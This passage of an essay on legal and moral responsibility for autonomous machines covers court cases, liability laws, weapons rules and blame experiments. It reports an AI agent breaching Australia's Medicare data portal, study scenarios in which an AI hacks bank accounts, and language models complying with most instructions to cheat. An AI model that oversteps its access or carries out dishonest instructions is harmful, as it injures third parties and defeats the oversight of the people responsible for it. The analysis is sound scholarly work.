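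The tribunal based the award on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so it did not compare the airline's testing with what a careful company would have done. It inferred carelessness mostly from the wrong answer, much as people would if a clerk had misinformed Moffatt. An employer would be vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake, and the tribunal likewise held the airline liable, without having to decide whether software can be an employee.

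The result is sensible but settles little, because small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts and Air Canada barely explained its argument. The case also does not establish anything about learned behaviour, since the chatbot Moffatt used in November 2022 may have been giving scripted answers.

### Laws written for autonomous and learning systems

California's legislature has barred a defence like the airline's. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

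If the robot had hit the pedestrian in California, AB 316 would prevent the developer and the operating company from defending themselves by saying that the policy chose the manoeuvre on its own. The law does not change what the pedestrian must prove, and it expressly preserves other defences. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Matthias's argument can therefore return as an argument about foreseeability, and a developer may still win a negligence case by arguing that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

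The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Three of its rules matter for machines that learn:

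- **Learning counts towards defectiveness.** Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects a product's safety. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- **Responsibility can continue after sale.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, which includes software it is able to update.
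- **Courts can help with proof.** They can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The invented robot is a simple case because its policy was frozen, so any defect was there on the day of sale. Suppose instead that the robot had learned to cut behind vans while working for the operating company. The developer might argue that the robot was safe when sold and learned the behaviour on the streets. That defence would fail if the developer could still send the robot new software, a power that a dog breeder doesn't have over a dog after selling it.

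One remaining defence comes close to Matthias's position. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. Any competent tester could have put a parked van on a simulated pavement, so the developer would have to pay for the broken wrist. If a policy failed in a way that no available method could have revealed, the victim might get nothing from the manufacturer.

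The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not invasions of privacy or purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. This matters for AI agents, which can do a lot of financial or privacy damage without physically harming anyone.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such agents run on trained language models, so learned behaviour probably mattered far more here than in either crash. The case would therefore test the law better than the crashes do, but the reported response has been political. A patient whose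 records an agent had only read might also find it hard to prove a loss, even though the agent's maker is known.

The delay causes a problem before the question of liability even comes up, because people can't demand an explanation or bring a claim over an incident they haven't heard of. A duty to report such incidents quickly might help victims more than a new theory of liability.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to break in. How much this would add depends on whether a victim must also prove carelessness. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up a federal regulator able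 to block dangerous models. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Who is guilty of a crime

After Herzberg's death, prosecutors charged the supervisor but not Uber. Polk (2019), the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes, gave no further reasons.

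The evidence against Vasquez was much more direct. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

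In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. So Vasquez was convicted of creating a risk, and no court convicted anyone of killing Herzberg. Himmelreich also distinguishes a risk from its outcome. Demirtas would say that Vasquez could only have been to blame for the risk.

The difference in how prosecutors treated the operator and Uber is harder to justify. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and had no effective measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked its recordings to see whether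 operators were watching the road.

These findings show corporate faults at Uber, even though no company was found guilty. They do not prove that Uber committed a crime, since an accident investigation has a different purpose and a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. Prosecutors must prove a particular offence beyond reasonable doubt, which is much easier with a video of one person's eyes than with years of decisions about staffing and software.

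Britain has tried to reassign responsibility for driving before accidents happen. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, regulators may authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives enough warning, and remains responsible for things like insurance. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

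If the company's car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not automatically take on the driver's criminal liability. It commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, and the crime is more serious if this leads to a death. Senior managers can also be guilty. If the company was honest and its car kills someone through an unforeseen mistake, there may be nobody to prosecute. Victims can still claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier Act, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

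Parliament thus accepted that in some cases no one may be criminally guilty, and relied on insurance and regulation instead. This seems reasonable, because the threat of losing an authorisation gives the whole company a reason to fix the fault, while convicting an honest engineer of dangerous driving would not make cars safer. Some bereaved families will still feel that a fine is no substitute for a trial. The scheme is also largely untested. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

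### Weapons and criminal intent

Criminal guilt is a greater problem in war, because a fine is an inadequate punishment for a massacre. Roach (2016) argues in *Holding Killer Robots Accountable?* that an autonomous weapon without mental states cannot have criminal intent, and that its commander may not have had the foreknowledge that command responsibility requires. If so, a court could convict neither, which makes Sparrow's question about who should stand trial a problem of legal proof.

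The British government disagrees that new law is necessary. In a statement quoted in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, it says there is no gap in how international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomy in weapons, because that law already regulates how states develop, buy and use weapons, whatever the technology.

Both positions could be correct, because they largely concern different defendants. A state may break its obligations by using a weapon it cannot direct at lawful targets, and may owe reparations, even if no individual had the intent that a war crime requires. Britain's statement is a good answer to the view that no rules apply, but it does not establish who might be held responsible in court for the deaths of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers.

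On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision shows that governments see a case for further rules, but it does not show that they accept Roach's diagnosis, because a state might want new rules to prevent unlawful attacks even if it believed that existing courts could already punish them.

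### The nearest human

Vasquez's conviction is close to what Madeleine Elish warned about in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can play a similar part in an automated system. The operator takes the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

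One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them suddenly in confusing conditions. People who look only at what the pilots did in those last minutes will miss the decisions that put them in that position.

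Much the same is true of Vasquez. She was at fault, because she was supposed to be watching the road and had been looking at her phone for several seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* understates her fault when it asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when a car fails to stop or alert its driver. Still, the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Uber had given her a monotonous job, removed her partner and seldom checked on her. It is hard to believe that she deserved a criminal record while nobody at Uber deserved even a charge.

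McGee fits Elish's description less well. He was steering with one hand, had his foot on the accelerator and said that watching the road was his job. Tesla's records were evidence against both him and the company. In three months, the car had cut him off from Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he would often pull over, restart it and drive on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

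The jury's verdict also suggests that a civil court can hold someone other than the nearest human liable. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said afterwards in a podcast that Tesla had until then avoided responsibility because the driver was the scapegoat. The punitive damages come closest to a public judgment that the company was morally to blame, because Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. But it is unclear what conduct the jury was condemning. Cummings thought it was punishing Tesla for concealing data after the crash. Tesla denies concealing anything and says the judge had ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages.

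Elish worries mostly about guilt and blame, because the nearest human seldom pays all the damages. If the pedestrian sued over her broken wrist, she would pursue the companies and their insurers. The supervisor's risk is that a manager names her in a statement, or that a prosecutor sees a recording of her looking at the wrong screen, though she has a much better excuse than Vasquez because she was doing her job.

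The British immunity is the clearest legal protection against prosecution for an automated car's driving, but it would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. It applies only to cars that regulators have judged safe without human monitoring, and Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be monitoring theirs. People who have the harder job of watching machines that still need it have no such immunity.

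## How people assign blame and act when they delegate to machines

When Danaher described the retribution gap, he predicted that people would look for someone to blame even if everyone had been careful. The cases of Vasquez and McGee can't test this prediction, because both had plainly done something wrong. Psychologists can instead vary the facts of an invented accident one at a time and measure how people's blame changes. They can also test whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

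### Whether people find someone to blame

In five experiments, Awad and Levine (2020) had Americans read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, the car had two drivers, one to drive and one to step in if the other made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in some experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death.

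When only one driver made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on that driver, human or not. When both did, they blamed the human more:

| Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
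| 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest setting safety standards through federal law instead. But the most representative sample showed the smallest difference, 2.6 points out of 100, which is weak support for that warning. The Miami jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla.

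People also judged a machine differently when it shared the driving with a human. A back-up machine that failed to step in received a blame score of 68 if the main driver was another machine, but 53 if the main driver was a person, although it had done the same thing in both cases. These scores combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so they don't show how much people blamed the machine itself.

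Like the human back-up drivers in these stories, the delivery robot's supervisor failed to step in, but unlike them, she had the excuse of being busy with another robot.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen adapted Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs the soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The final sample was 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

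Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, but still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.65 standard deviations. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average responsibility rating across pilot and general was about the same in both cases. The pattern was similar in all three countries.

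(A 2023 draft of the paper concludes that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems instead of humans. The ratings it reports for the general show the reverse.)

People evidently had little trouble finding someone to hold responsible, though one of their targets was a machine. Sparrow had expected people to resist holding a machine responsible. Danaher was right that people look for a target, and his worry that they may choose a bad one was justified. However, Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, so their experiment doesn't measure a desire for retribution. They also didn't vary how carefully the general had checked the aircraft, so some participants may have assumed he was careless.

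People may also react differently to a robot in person. In Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021), people who watched a robot on video showed some willingness to punish it, but people who met one in a laboratory wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Nearly all the participants in these experiments judged a written story, so all of the results should be treated with caution.

### How autonomy changes blame

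Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much a machine decided for itself. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts after dealing with a user. They rated the blame of each from 0 to 100:

| What the user chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
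|---|---|---|
| The goal (making money) and the method (hacking) | 47 | 87 |
| Only the goal | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 73 | 49 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal. The delivery robot is closest to the middle row, because the developer set a goal through the reward, and training produced the manoeuvre. If the result applies to this case, many people would blame the robot more than the people who set its goal.

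People would probably still take the developer into account, though. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI, and they blamed the user less than when the story had no developer. They judged the developer much the same way in a story where the developer ran the tests but ignored the results. This is surprising because ignoring a known danger usually seems worse than failing to look for one. But the two stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

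Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can hold a human more responsible for harm when the human works with a machine instead of another person. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants considered stories in which a two-member team at a bank mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The stories didn't make clear which member caused the problem. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person.

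They did this even when asked to imagine being that team member. In the first experiment, people gave themselves 48 points when they had worked with an AI and 41 with a person. The second experiment suggests this was because people thought the AI had less freedom to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, which left them more room to choose among analyses, but the difference appeared in all four experiments.

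These results seem to conflict with the finding that people blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the method. This is probably because Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided to hack the accounts, while the loan stories didn't say where the mistake came from. People seem to blame whoever visibly chose the harmful act, and to lean towards blaming the human when they can't tell who chose it. So public reaction to the broken wrist might depend on whether the first news report says "Robot darts out from behind van", which would direct attention to the machine, or "Robot and supervisor fail to prevent collision", which would direct it to the supervisor.

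None of these experiments compares a machine that learned its behaviour with one that followed a programmer's written rule, although Matthias's argument depends on that difference. None compares a robot's owner with a dog's owner either. A single experiment could make both comparisons. Participants would read about the same collision behind a van, caused by a courier, a dog, a robot with a written rule or a robot with a learned policy, and would be told that everyone involved had taken proper care. If they blamed the dog's owner as much as the owner of the robot with the learned policy, ordinary moral judgment would support the comparison with trained animals.

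### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

A court can't order a robot to pay, so jurors who would like to blame it have to assign its share of the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives that share. They asked 199 American mock jurors to each judge two stories about harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, about 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one.

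The jurors then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again. Three of them had started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

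Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C took fault away from the company and more than doubled the victim's share. The pedestrian in the delivery case lost $60,000. If these jurors were deciding her case and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she would be entitled to $54,000 under juror A's division, $52,800 under juror B's and $45,000 under juror C's.

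Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the judgments that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. If the company had taken over the AI's whole share, it would have borne more fault in 71 of these, and the victim or the user ended up with some of that extra fault. This comparison is right if a company should answer for its machine as an employer answers for an employee. If the comparison is instead with a proportional increase like juror B's, fault moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments.

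One juror gave 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data to the AI and none to the company behind it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy, but a juror may still do so unprompted.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. If jurors shift fault to a user who has no money, the victim could then collect from the company, but this would not help her if they shift fault to her. The evidence is also limited because the jurors decided alone and online. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the news about legal persons, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts.

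### Whether blame is deserved

The mock jurors' answers illustrate why experiments can't settle who deserves blame. Juror C raised the victim's share of the blame from 10% to 25% between the two rounds, although the victim's conduct was the same in both. At most one of those figures can be right, and even a very large survey would show only which one more jurors chose.

People's blame ratings can also depend on details that should not matter. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 for the same innocent request in the earlier experiment with an undivided AI. A company can't make its customers less blameworthy by describing its software as two components instead of one, so these ratings don't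 measure how much blame people deserve.

However, experiments can test philosophical claims that are partly about what people think or feel. For example, Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap relies on robust intuitions as well as theories. Experiments can measure those intuitions and test how robust they are.

Kneer and Christen's results give some support to a partial gap. Participants assigned about as much responsibility overall when the pilot was an AI as when the pilot was human, but they assigned part of it to the AI, which most theories would not allow. They held the general more responsible than in the version with a human pilot, but less responsible than the human pilot in that version. So if the AI can't be responsible, some of the responsibility that people want to assign belongs to no one. Carro and Lagnado's results count against a gap, because they show that the intuition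 behind it changes when a diagram is redrawn and so is not very robust.

Königs thinks that only convention makes people treat the lack of a responsible person as an insult. Similar ratings in three countries suggest that the wish to hold someone responsible is not a local habit, but all three are rich democracies, and the ratings don't show whether the wish would fade as people got used to machines. Kiener suggests that people who get honest answers have little need for blame. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants a careful engineer's explanation of the accident and seeing whether they still wanted someone to blame.

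### Whether delegation weakens restraint

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people act before anyone blames them. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one US cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

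In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. They gave the machine its instructions in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** They wrote down which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six.
- **A goal.** They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

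The less precisely people had to specify the behaviour, the less honest they were:

| Method | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Writing rules | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, gave nearly the same figures even though participants could choose whether to use the machine, which about half did. The categories are not perfectly comparable, because the dial had five settings between its extremes, while the training data offered only one. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

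Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. That fits the finding that people who set goals for the machine were less honest than people who wrote explicit rules. It doesn't explain why people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Having something else make the false report may be enough to make cheating easier.

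These participants still had control in Matthias's sense. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do with each set of training data, the most common answer was right each time. Someone who chose the data full of sixes could foresee the result and is to blame for it, although she never wrote "report a six". Similarly, the developer of the delivery robot might have hesitated to write "pass parked vans at full speed" but felt comfortable with a formula that rewarded speed heavily. If the developer could foresee roughly what that formula would produce, the lack of a written instruction does not excuse it.

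Later experiments compared machines with human assistants. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

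The larger difference was in how often human and machine assistants obeyed. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

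A courier might also disobey or complain if a manager told him to ride round blind corners at full speed, whereas the delivery robot follows its policy. Replacing him therefore removes a check on the company as well as someone to blame. The experiments support this only indirectly, since they involved small sums and lies rather than physical danger, and individuals who answered to nobody rather than companies with lawyers and insurers.

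People may also show less restraint when they expect to avoid blame. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, who found that people in charge can escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. A manager who knows this has one more reason to give a machine a profitable goal without asking how the machine will reach it.
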